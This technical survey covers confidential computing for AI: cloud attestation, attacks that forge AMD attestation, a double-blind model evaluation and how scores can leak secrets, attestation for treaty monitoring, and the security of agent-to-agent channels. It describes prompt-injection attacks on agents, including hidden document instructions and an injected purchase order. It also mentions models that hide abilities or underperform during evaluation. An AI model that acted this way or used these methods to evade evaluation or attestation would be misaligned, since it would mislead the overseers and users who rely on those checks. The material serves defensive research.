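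On Azure, TDX's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software that runs inside the TEE, beneath the customer's operating system. This layer manages a virtual security chip that provides the measurements of the customer's software. A model owner therefore has to trust Microsoft's layer to report correctly which loader is running. The post quotes Microsoft's documentation, which calls the start-up process "opaque to the user".

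Amazon's attestation document is the simplest to check because a single chain of signatures covers both the software's measurements and the company that runs it. An attacker can't use TEE.fail to forge the document because it doesn't rely on Intel's keys.

A model owner who mainly fears outsiders with stolen Intel keys could therefore choose Azure or Amazon, or add a custody endorsement to Google's quotes once Google offers one. An owner who distrusts the cloud company itself can't verify everything beneath the loader on any of the three.

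### Software attacks on AMD in 2026

Several attacks in 2026 compromised AMD's attestation without physical equipment. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, use to derive their attestation keys. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host and the ability to replace the firmware in the motherboard's storage, and an operator has both.

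AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version so that a flaw in old firmware cannot compromise newer versions. The chip starts with a root secret for version 255 and hashes it once for each step down:

secret for version v − 1 = H(secret for version v)

Version 10 of the firmware receives only its own secret, from which it can compute version 9's secret but not version 11's. Shen and Qin installed old firmware and used a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the secure processor. They then exploited missing write protection in the chip to recover the root secret. With that secret, an attacker can compute the key for any version and sign a false report that the machine is running fully updated firmware.

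AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. That reply is unconvincing, because versioned keys are meant to contain flaws in old firmware. The original flaw is in read-only code that AMD cannot change on chips it has sold. The key AMD issues to cloud companies doesn't avoid the problem either, because AMD delivers it through a channel that the ordinary attestation key protects. The safest response for a model owner is to refuse Milan processors.

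Other attacks exploit the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked misroutes memory traffic during start-up, which lets a malicious host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time and required no code inside the virtual machine. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) used the same network to make AMD's secure processor write values the attacker chose.

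According to Shen and Qin, AMD has released updates for this kind of attack and raised the firmware's version number, so a key management service can refuse machines that lack the updates. That check works only on processors whose root secret is still safe.

No comparable update is available for TEE.fail. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, because such a fix requires a new memory encryption engine. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain viable for the foreseeable future. The Ritual post is more optimistic about the Trustless TEE Initiative, which is researching chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing such a chip would tend to destroy the key, but this part of the programme alone will take four years.

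## Google DeepMind's evaluation with a secret model and a secret test

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its models without seeing the weights and without showing Google their questions. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's online service gives the company a readable copy. The questions can then end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and the next model can score well because it was trained on the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing an exam in advance. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot's technical report, cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

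The alternative is for the company to give the evaluator the model's weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret. Contracts and promises not to log the questions can help, but the evaluator has to trust the company to keep them.

### Who took part

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the code that runs it |
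| Google Cloud | The machine and the attestation service |
| AVERI | Ran one test and graded the answers |
| MLCommons | The prompts for AVERI's test |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran the other test with its own prompts |
| OpenMined | PySyft, the software that coordinates the exchange |

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

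Its prompts came from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons, whose *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. The pilot used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covering subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used private prompts meant to draw out content harmful specifically in Singapore.

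The model ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU, under Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for joint computations on secret data. OpenMined had tested the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but that test used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so a leak would not have harmed either side.

### How both sides approve one program

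In Anthropic's design, all parties can read the loader because it contains no secrets. An evaluation is harder to arrange because each side brings its own code as well as its own data, and may want to hide parts of both. Trask and colleagues' protocol works like this:

1. The two sides agree to run a test. One of them starts the confidential virtual machine and pays for it, which gives that side the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
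2. Each side asks the machine for evidence of the software it is running.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
4. The model owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the evaluation code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and tells the machine whether it approves.
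6. Once both have approved, the machine runs the program and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose when they submitted the code.

Either side can black out parts of its code in step 5. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list could include multiplying two matrices, for example, but not opening a network connection. Code that only multiplies matrices can give a wrong answer, but it cannot send the prompts to anybody.

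In the pilot, AVERI could not read all the code that handled its prompts to Gemini. Google's code relies on its own functions, and the partners judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted the limitation. The design calls for programs to send no outgoing messages or only tightly limited ones, but AVERI could not confirm this for code it could not read, even with a matching measurement.

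### What each side could see

| | Google | Evaluator | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Prompts | No | Yes | Those it supplied to AVERI |
| Answers | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Scores | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers in either test. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. An overview diagram in the technical report shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, but AVERI received the answers themselves. The partners do not describe how Singapore's test was graded, so the table is based on the assumption that it worked the same way.

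Google's entries for prompts and answers assume that the hidden code was honest and that the attestation was sound.

### Google checked its own machine

Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that its services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google could therefore have made its service approve a machine with no protection, and an evaluator who relied on that approval would have sent it the prompts. There is no sign that Google did this, and getting caught would have been very embarrassing, but the evaluators could have relied on Google's good behaviour without a TEE.

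The technical report sets a stricter standard for attestation, in which each participant verifies the evidence for itself and the software has reproducible builds. In the pilot, Google's operating system for Confidential Space also fell short of this standard. Google publishes the system's source code and reference values, and outsiders have validated the build process, but they cannot reproduce a build because its inputs include private signing keys.

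Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in June, in *Verifiable, private AI*, that Confidential Space customers could have Intel Trust Authority check the evidence instead of Google. The partners may have set up their tests before then.

| Change | What the evaluator gains | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Intel verifies the evidence | Google can no longer approve a fake machine by itself | Google still supplies the operating system and holds the hardware |
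| The evaluator verifies the evidence | It needs no verification service | It needs expertise and reference values it can trust |
| A separate company runs the machine | Google's staff have no access to the hardware | Google has to trust that company with its weights |

Using Intel would add no new party to trust, since the evaluator already relies on Intel's chips. Changing the operator is a bigger step. TEE.fail showed that someone who has physical possession of an Intel server can break the protection alone with cheap equipment. This contradicts the argument Trask and colleagues made the following year, that a cloud company could break it only by colluding with the chip maker. A neutral data centre would suit both sides better than a machine belonging to either of them, provided that both trust its guards.

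### What the partners published

The technical report describes the protocol, the hardware, the kinds of prompt and several weaknesses. It omits the scores, the running times and the number of prompts each evaluator used. Its figure for the slowdown, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot.

The evaluation showed that a large AI company and two evaluators were willing to put real secrets into the same machine, which Trask and colleagues regard as the main test of the method. Readers don't learn how safe Gemini is. The legal agreements and code review took longer than the computing.

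The report also contains no results from attempts to break into the system. That is a serious omission, because a new system of this kind is likely to have faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security audit that found 28 issues, eight of them severe, in a TEE system that WhatsApp built to process private messages. One issue was that the machine loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have added a line that made the system run malicious code, and users' phones would still have received the approved measurement. WhatsApp fixed the problems the auditors describe, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Gemini pilot had similar ones.

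### How much a score gives away

A result that leaves the machine discloses something about the secrets inside, even if both sides agreed to release it. The most it can disclose depends on how many different results are possible:

maximum disclosure in bits = number of runs × log₂(number of possible results)

A score on 1,000 questions is one of 1,001 numbers, from 0 to 1,000, so it can carry at most log₂(1,001) bits, or just under 10.

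| What leaves the machine | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One pass or fail for the whole test | 1 bit |
| A score rounded to a whole per cent | 6.7 bits |
| An exact score out of 1,000 | 10 bits |
| A pass or fail for each question | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 answers of 300 tokens, at four bytes per token | 9.6 million bits |

A dishonest evaluator could use those 10 bits to leak secret data instead of reporting a score. For example, its program could read nine bits of a secret and report them as a number between 0 and 511, which would look like an ordinary result. At 10 bits per run, stealing a 40-gigabyte model would take about 32 billion runs, which is impractical, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only 26.

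Even honest scoring can leak information if one side controls what changes between runs. Suppose Google saw the scores and suspected that a certain question was in the test. It could submit a second version of the model, altered only to get that question wrong. If the score fell from 731 to 730, Google would know that the question was in the test. Similarly, an evaluator entitled only to totals could find out whether the model got a question right by dropping that question and comparing the two scores.

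Joint approval is meant to catch these tricks before anything runs. Google can refuse a scoring program that reads the weights directly, and an evaluator can refuse to repeat the test on a slightly different model. Because reviewers make mistakes, limits on the output are a useful second defence. The parties can fix the set of questions, cap the number of runs and round the score. However, an evaluator who sees only whole percentages can miss an improvement of three questions in 1,000.

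AVERI received the model's full answers, the last row of the table. Google probably risked little by sharing them, because paying customers receive the model's answers anyway and one safety test yields too few answers to be much use for distillation. Full answers also let the graders see what the model wrote, which matters when judging whether a reply is dangerous.

Some evaluators want to look inside the model as well. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed audits in which the evaluator can record a model's activations or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a trial on the servers of their company, Tinfoil, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential mode added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4% when the recording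 tool was attached. Most of the difference arises because the tool has to switch off CUDA graphs, which normally keep confidential mode's overhead low.

Activations are much riskier to release than answers. One vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers contains 65,536 bits, and an evaluator who took enough matching inputs and outputs for one layer off the machine could solve for its weights, as an operator could with a private adapter. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the machine. A program that works with activations is also harder to review than one that counts correct answers, because the model owner has to judge what someone could reconstruct from the output.

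### The attestable audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, had built a system at the University of Cambridge that releases less information than Google DeepMind's evaluation and gives stronger proof of which model was tested. The auditor and the model owner each check the TEE's attestation quote and upload their encrypted files. The TEE hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, runs the test and produces a single overall result. It then signs a statement linking the result to the three hashes and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

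In the same design, when the company offers the model to users after the audit, a TEE checks that the weights match the hash in the log before it answers and attaches evidence of the match to each answer.

Trask and colleagues describe no equivalent for Gemini, so an outsider can't confirm that the weights in the pilot are the ones Google's customers use. A company that wanted a good safety score could submit a more cautious version of its model. Schnabl and colleagues' method would reveal the substitution, but only if the company also serves the model from a TEE.

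The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues therefore used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights compressed to four bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| | TEE, four CPU cores | Four CPU cores without a TEE | GPU without a TEE, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
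| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The lower accuracy in the first two columns comes mainly from compressing the model and giving it less room for text, not from the TEE. Amazon's enclaves need a larger machine to provide the same four cores, which accounts for most of the extra cost over an ordinary CPU.

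Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their own prices, that is the ratio for the CPU without a TEE. With the TEE, the ratio is about 48, though 100,000 tokens still cost less than six dollars. The delay matters more, because the TEE takes about 15 hours to do a job that the GPU finishes in eight minutes. The Gemini pilot's confidential GPU should avoid most of that delay.

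Amazon both runs these machines and vouches for them, so the prototype depends on one company, much as the pilot depends on Google. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makes of TEE so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This would make the result harder to fake, but it would also make the secrets easier to steal because a thief would need to break only one of the machines.

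### Monitoring developers under rules or treaties

AVERI and Google both wanted their test to work, but a regulator, or a country that has signed an AI treaty, may have to check a developer that would prefer to hide something.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that TEEs could help show that a model's evaluation was genuine. The machine would run only code that both countries had approved, and neither would see the other's secrets. Inspectors could compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights in use. NIST, the American standards agency, has shown some interest in the method too, and is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer and the owner of the test data.

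Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that the same machines could enforce safety rules without anybody reading users' conversations. The approved software would send every prompt through a safety filter and log the computing it used. An auditor would only need to check that this software was running. She also expects companies to pay for much of the development, because they already sell private AI services that must solve the same problems. A regulator would then add checks to existing equipment, which is easier than making companies install something new.

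Another proposal, *Auditor in a box*, would put an open-source language model in a TEE to check a laboratory's internal practices repeatedly. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar "evaluations bot", which could study secret material and report only a harmless conclusion. They warn that the bot would have to resist manipulation. A laboratory could presumably hide instructions to the auditor in its own documents. The laboratory would want to limit the length and form of the report, since a page of free text can reveal far more than a score.

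The case against relying on TEEs is strongest for treaties. A government that wants to cheat can get into its own data centres and spend heavily on extracting a chip's keys. It might also pressure a chip maker to certify keys for signing false evidence. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to depend only on chip makers in one country, and finds no settled answer on who should create and certify the keys. Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether existing chips could withstand an attack by a state, and thought a replacement might take several years.

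Attestation also covers only the machines that somebody asks about. An operator can run approved software in one virtual machine and start a second, unapproved one beside it. Gloria Z works through a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator secretly diverts 1% of this capacity, then

time to reach 10²⁴ operations = 10²⁴ / (0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

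That is about 116 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose fellowship supported her work, has proposed a treaty in which 10²⁴ operations is the strict limit. All the attestations in the building could be genuine while this happened.

Auditors could also look for the missing computation by metering electricity and network traffic, or by re-running a random sample of the declared work. Or they could demand, without warning, a calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. Gloria Z doubts that anyone yet knows how to combine such checks to limit hidden computing tightly enough. Some of them also conflict with the TEE's privacy. For example, NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off the detailed counts of a chip's activity that an auditor could use.

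Scale was another objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that TEEs were better suited to checks on a single GPU than to proving what happened in a full training run. The trial with GLM-5.1 has since shown that an evaluation can run on eight GPUs, but the largest training runs use many thousands.

Even a perfectly secure evaluation can produce the wrong result about how dangerous a model is. The developer may have trained the model to hide an ability, the model may underperform of its own accord, or the evaluators may not know how to draw the ability out. Scher and Thiergart expect these scientific problems to take longer to solve than the security ones.

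National regulators need less from a TEE than treaty inspectors do. They can enter a company's buildings, question its staff and punish false statements, so the TEE only has to make cheating difficult and leave evidence of it. For treaties, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could watch the evaluations in person, or that both countries could use a data centre they jointly trust. Inspectors would see more of the developer's secrets than a TEE would reveal, but countries could start sending them without waiting for better chips.

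## Attested communication between organisations' AI agents

In Google DeepMind's pilot, both sides approved a fixed program before it ran. AI agents are harder to approve in advance because an agent's next message depends on what it has just read. An agent is a language model that plans a task, calls software tools and sends requests to other agents. A travel company's agent might ask an airline's agent for a refund, and the airline's agent might pass part of the work to a bank's. Each organisation has to decide whether to deal with a program it did not write and whose owner can change it at any time.

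In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey confidential computing for agents. They consider several hardware components mature enough for targeted use, but find no established framework that combines them to protect a whole system of agents.

### One request between two organisations

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes checks that each organisation runs in front of its own agents. The checks are ordinary code outside the language model, so a persuasive message cannot change their outcome. Each organisation has its own certificate authority, which issues certificates to its agents. The organisations exchange their authorities' public keys in advance, forming a federation with no central authority.

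Suppose an agent at Organisation 1 asks an agent at Organisation 2 for a student's record. In the design, Organisation 2 handles the request like this:

1. **Identity.** The calling agent has signed the request with its private key. Its identifier is the hash of its public key, so an impostor with a different key has a different identifier.
2. **Federation membership.** Organisation 2 checks that Organisation 1's authority issued the certificate, that the certificate has not expired and that Organisation 2 has not revoked its partner. Each authority may vouch only for its own agents.
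3. **Attestation of the answering agent.** Organisation 2 compares its own agent's model, tools and system prompt (the model's standing instructions) with the approved versions.
4. **Policy.** Organisation 2 checks every database call the agent makes. A request from Organisation 1 may read its records but not change them.
5. **Log.** Each allowed action becomes a signed entry with the caller's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs. The entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain.

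Step 3 protects Organisation 2 against tampering with its own agent, but it gives Organisation 1 no evidence, because the check is an internal comparison and produces no signed report.

The software that Nguyen and Husain released works in the other direction. Organisation 1's authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into its agent's identity token, and the agent's host signs a report of what is running now. Organisation 2 checks that the two match, which can catch an intruder who swaps the model on an otherwise uncompromised machine. But Organisation 1 supplies both the token and the report, so it can lie in either. ATI does not use a TEE quote, which would replace the host's report with one from the hardware.

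### What the tests covered

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with the offices of a university, and ran 14 attacks. They aimed for 75 trials of each attack, using five wordings, five language models and three repetitions. A panel of five AI models judged whether each attack had failed.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
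| Certificate from outside the federation | 53% | 100% |
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Order from another organisation to change records | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in a document | 51% | 52% |
| Private data from two offices combined | 31% | 32% |
| Average of all 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

For three of the attacks, including the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the results from how the checks work. The average for the other 11 attacks rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with ATI as without it, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, far less time than a call to a language model takes.

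Without ATI, an attack usually failed only because the language model refused to cooperate. Two models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them 93% of the time. No model resisted the swap, because the replacement did its job and gave the model nothing suspicious to detect.

The perfect score against swapped models shows that the comparison works when the host's reports are true. No test included a host that sent false reports, and the monitor ran in the same process as the agent. The ban on changing another organisation's records scores below 100% because the rule is checked only when the agent calls the database's write function.

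A larger gap is that all eight organisations ran in one process. It checked the caller's certificate and attested an agent only where the request first entered the federation. When Organisation 1's agent then contacted Organisation 2's, the only entry check was whether the partner had been revoked. Organisation 2's policy rules still applied to each database call, but the tests did not measure steps 1 to 3 between two organisations, which is the situation ATI is meant for.

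The simulated organisations also shared one log, whereas in a real deployment each would have its own. Deleting the newest entries leaves the rest of the chain valid, and anyone with the signing key can rewrite the entire log. If Organisation 1 disputed what its agent had asked for, Organisation 2's log alone would not be enough to settle the dispute. Nguyen and Husain suggest using outside witnesses or hardware-protected signing keys.

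The problem grows if Organisation 2's agent passes part of the request to a third organisation. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find no deployed standard for verifying such a chain, in which each step should narrow what the next agent may do. On Apple's servers, one node can check the next on the phone's behalf, but Apple approves the software on both, whereas a chain of companies has no common approver.

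### Listening in with a genuine quote

If Organisation 2's agent ran in a TEE, it could send Organisation 1 a quote before receiving anything secret. The two agents would normally connect over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The TLS certificate identifies the organisation and the quote identifies the software, but they may come from different machines.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, analyse an attack that exploits this. The attacker can redirect Organisation 1's traffic and has stolen the key for Organisation 2's TLS certificate, but cannot get into the TEE. If the quote contains only a nonce, the attack works like this:

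1. Organisation 1's agent connects to the attacker's computer, which presents Organisation 2's certificate.
2. The attacker forwards the agent's nonce to the real TEE and passes back the genuine quote.
3. The agent accepts the quote and sends its secret request.
4. The attacker reads the request, forwards it to the TEE over a separate connection and returns the real answer.

Organisation 1 gets the right answer and has no reason to suspect anything. This is called a relay attack. Unlike the forged quotes in TEE.fail, it requires no stolen attestation key.

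The defence is channel binding, which *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) describes as ensuring that the party in a conversation is the one that was attested. As in Anthropic's design, the quote includes the hash of a key. How well this protects a live conversation depends on which key is hashed.

| What the quote includes | What the attacker must steal from the TEE | How long the theft is useful |
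|---|---|---|
| A nonce only | Nothing | Not applicable |
| The hash of a reusable TLS key | That private key | Until the owner replaces the key |
| The hash of this session's key share | This session's secret number | One session |

An early design, *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), put the binding information in the TLS certificate so that the TLS software needed few changes. If the certificate's private key leaks, an attacker can use it on an ordinary computer and keep getting genuine quotes for that key from the real TEE.

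### Binding the quote to one session

TLS 1.3 normally creates a new encryption key for each session. Each side picks a secret number and sends a key share computed from it. In a toy version, the rule is

key share = 5^secret mod 23

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. Organisation 1 picks 6 and sends 8. Organisation 2's TEE picks 7 and sends 17. Each side raises the other's share to the power of its own secret, and both get the same session key:

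17⁶ mod 23 = 8⁷ mod 23 = 12

Now suppose that the TEE's quote includes the hash of 17. The attacker can send Organisation 1 either of two key shares.

| Share that the attacker sends | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10, from the attacker's own secret, 3 | The quote has the hash of 17, so Organisation 1 rejects it |
| 17, copied from the TEE | The quote matches, but the attacker cannot compute the session key without the TEE's secret |

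An attacker could find the secret in this example by trying every number, but real TLS uses numbers far too large for that.

Gu, Chen and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, adds this check without changing the application or its TLS software. A program in the confidential virtual machine detects the server's key share and requests a quote containing its hash. On the client's computer, a temporary gate lets the opening message through but holds back everything else until the quote passes. The design relies on the approved kernel and TLS software to keep the secret number inside the virtual machine, because monitoring network traffic cannot prove that it stays there.

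In tests on confidential virtual machines from Hygon, a Chinese processor maker, one-kilobyte requests took 57% to 66% less time with TLSLatch than with an existing gateway that puts one encrypted connection inside another. TLSLatch also has a faster mode that checks many connections together afterwards. It suits partners who already trust each other, since a request may have reached the wrong machine by the time the check fails.

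The timing of attestation is disputed. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue against exchanging quotes during the handshake, the opening stage of TLS, in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. They analysed seven kinds of binding, including a nonce combined with the server's public key, and found that none prevented relay attacks if a key leaked. One resulting entry in the public catalogue of software flaws has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Contrast, the confidential container product that BadAML also affected, was still vulnerable according to the September draft.

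Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when both sides can derive a value called an exporter from the session's secret keys and include it in the quote. Sardar (2026) warns in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that evidence without this link remains open to relay. TLSLatch's binding is not among the seven in the draft, but TLSLatch attests during the handshake. Its quote contains no value derived from the shared secret, although Sardar and colleagues consider one necessary. In their security argument, Gu, Chen and colleagues instead assume that TLSLatch endorses only key shares whose secrets stay in the TEE. They accept that a leaked session secret would defeat this argument.

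Sakurai is less worried about quotes that include a TLS key. An attacker would need physical access to extract the private key, Sakurai reasons, so proof that a trustworthy organisation holds the machine also protects against relay. But Sardar and colleagues point out that a key can be exposed without physical access. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw that could make them return poor random numbers while reporting success. Software that uses such numbers may generate a key that an attacker can guess, even if the machine is physically secure.

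### Attesting both ends

Organisation 2 may also want evidence before it sends a student's record to Organisation 1. In mutual attestation, each side checks the other's quote. TLSLatch does this while the TLS handshake is under way:

1. Organisation 1's confidential virtual machine sends a quote with the hash of its own key share.
2. Organisation 2 checks the quote, then returns one that covers both its own key share and the hash it has just verified.
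3. Organisation 1 checks that quote before sending its request.

Each hash also includes a label for the client or the server, so an attacker cannot pass off one side's quote as the other's.

After attestation, both organisations know which software is at each end of the connection, if the attestation keys are sound and each side has reference values for the other's program. They do not know what that software will do with a message after decrypting it. If the receiving agent copies the text into an outside tool, an ordinary log or an employee's screen, the protection does not extend to that copy.

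### Many agents in one protected machine

Agents that exchange hundreds of messages could avoid most of this network traffic by running in the same TEE. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which runs many agents that do not trust one another in a single AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

AMD's processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. In Omega, a small monitor runs at the highest level. The software that schedules agents and carries their messages runs below it, and the agents and language model run at the lowest level. Each agent has its own memory and no direct network access. An agent must go through the scheduling software to use a tool or contact another agent, and that software checks the request against a policy.

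The policy can limit the damage when somebody deceives the language model. In one of Bodea and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, and an attacker hides text saying that guitars must come in pairs. A rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second order. Another attack adds $1,000 to a $125 transfer. The policy requires the user to approve that payment, which helps only if the user notices the wrong amount.

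Omega reduces the cost of attestation by measuring each component once and reusing the result.

| What Omega attests | Time | Needed again for the next request? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds | No |
| Language model | 15.6 seconds | No |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | No |
| User's input and the agent's output | About 0.2 seconds | Yes |

These steps take 25.7 seconds in sequence for the first request. Ten requests need about 27.5 seconds of attestation in total, compared with 257 seconds if Omega repeated every step. The platform's quote includes the user's nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of a public key. The key also protects the user's later requests, so the binding lasts beyond one message.

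Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine. Omega started an agent 181 times as fast and used about a tenth of the memory. Messages between agents took a seventh to a third of the time. Complete steps in web tasks were only 5% to 20% faster, because the language model takes up much of the time in both setups. Omega was 36% slower per step than ordinary containers, which have no hardware protection.

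These results come from a prototype without the privilege levels or the trusted boot, so it lacked the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from the software that polices them. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time. That estimate seems plausible, but nobody has yet tested whether the complete design contains a hostile agent.

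Two companies that used Omega together would also need to agree on who supplies it. The monitor and scheduling software control both companies' agents, so each company has to review them or trust somebody who has. Omega's security depends on components behaving as expected after they pass attestation, and Omega does not defend against a component being taken over later.

### Sharing memory between two protected machines

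A less drastic arrangement would let each organisation keep its own confidential virtual machine but share some memory with the other. Current hardware does not support this, because a page of memory is either private to one virtual machine or visible to the hypervisor. Two virtual machines on the same server therefore have to encrypt everything they exchange.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, change this for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, Arm's counterpart to TDX and SEV-SNP. They add about 1,800 lines to the trusted firmware that manages confidential virtual machines. Sharing then works as follows:

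1. The firmware gives each virtual machine a unique identifier and includes it in the attestation evidence.
2. Each owner attests the other's virtual machine and passes the verified identifier to its own.
3. One virtual machine offers a region of its memory to the other, naming it by its identifier, and decides whether the other may write to it or only read it.
4. The second virtual machine accepts, also by identifier, and the firmware connects it to the region.

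A hostile virtual machine cannot join, because each side must name the other. The hypervisor cannot read the region either, so the two machines can exchange data without encrypting it.

This took 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages through memory that the hypervisor can see, with larger reductions for larger messages. Sending unencrypted messages through that memory was just as fast, so the reduction comes entirely from skipping encryption.

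Virtual machines can also share one copy of a language model instead of each loading its own.

| Model | Memory saved with two virtual machines | Memory saved with three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21.0% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.3% | 44.4% |

No commercial processor had Arm's confidential computing features at the time, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a small Arm board that imitated the protected environment in software, without the hardware isolation. The effect of shared memory on speed could differ on a processor with that isolation.

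The same change would require new hardware on AMD SEV-SNP. Whenever software accesses a protected page, AMD's processors check a table that assigns the page to one virtual machine and has no room for a second owner. Intel TDX enforces a similar rule in the TDX Module, which is software, so Abdollahi and colleagues see no inherent hardware obstacle. Intel would still have to change and sign the module.

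Shared memory helps only when both organisations use the same server. It also requires more trust in the other organisation's program than sending a message does. If a model owner shares its weights this way, the other virtual machine can read them. The owner can later revoke access to the shared memory, but it cannot erase a copy the other program has already made.

### Exchanging a model's internal data

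Agents normally exchange text. Two copies of the same model could also exchange activations or a key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue from a prompt without processing it again. This would save the receiving copy some computation.

ATI and Omega do not exchange such data between organisations. CAEC comes closest, because virtual machines with different owners could use it to share model weights after attestation. Its shared memory could presumably hold activations or a cache too, but Abdollahi and colleagues tested only messages and models.

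Sending a cache would disclose much more than sending a reply. For Llama 3 8B, with two-byte numbers, the cache takes up

32 layers × 2 × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

compared with about four bytes of text. A 1,000-token prompt therefore becomes 131 megabytes. The cache also reflects everything the model has read, including system prompts and private documents that the agent would leave out of its answer. As the earlier section on split models showed, unprotected activations can give away both prompts and weights.

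Sending the cache from one TEE to another would hide it from both companies' administrators, but the receiving program could still read all of it. The sender would need to know that this program uses the cache only for the agreed task and erases it afterwards. Even then, the program's answers could leak some of the information, just as the agreed score of a secret evaluation can.

### Proving that a filter ran

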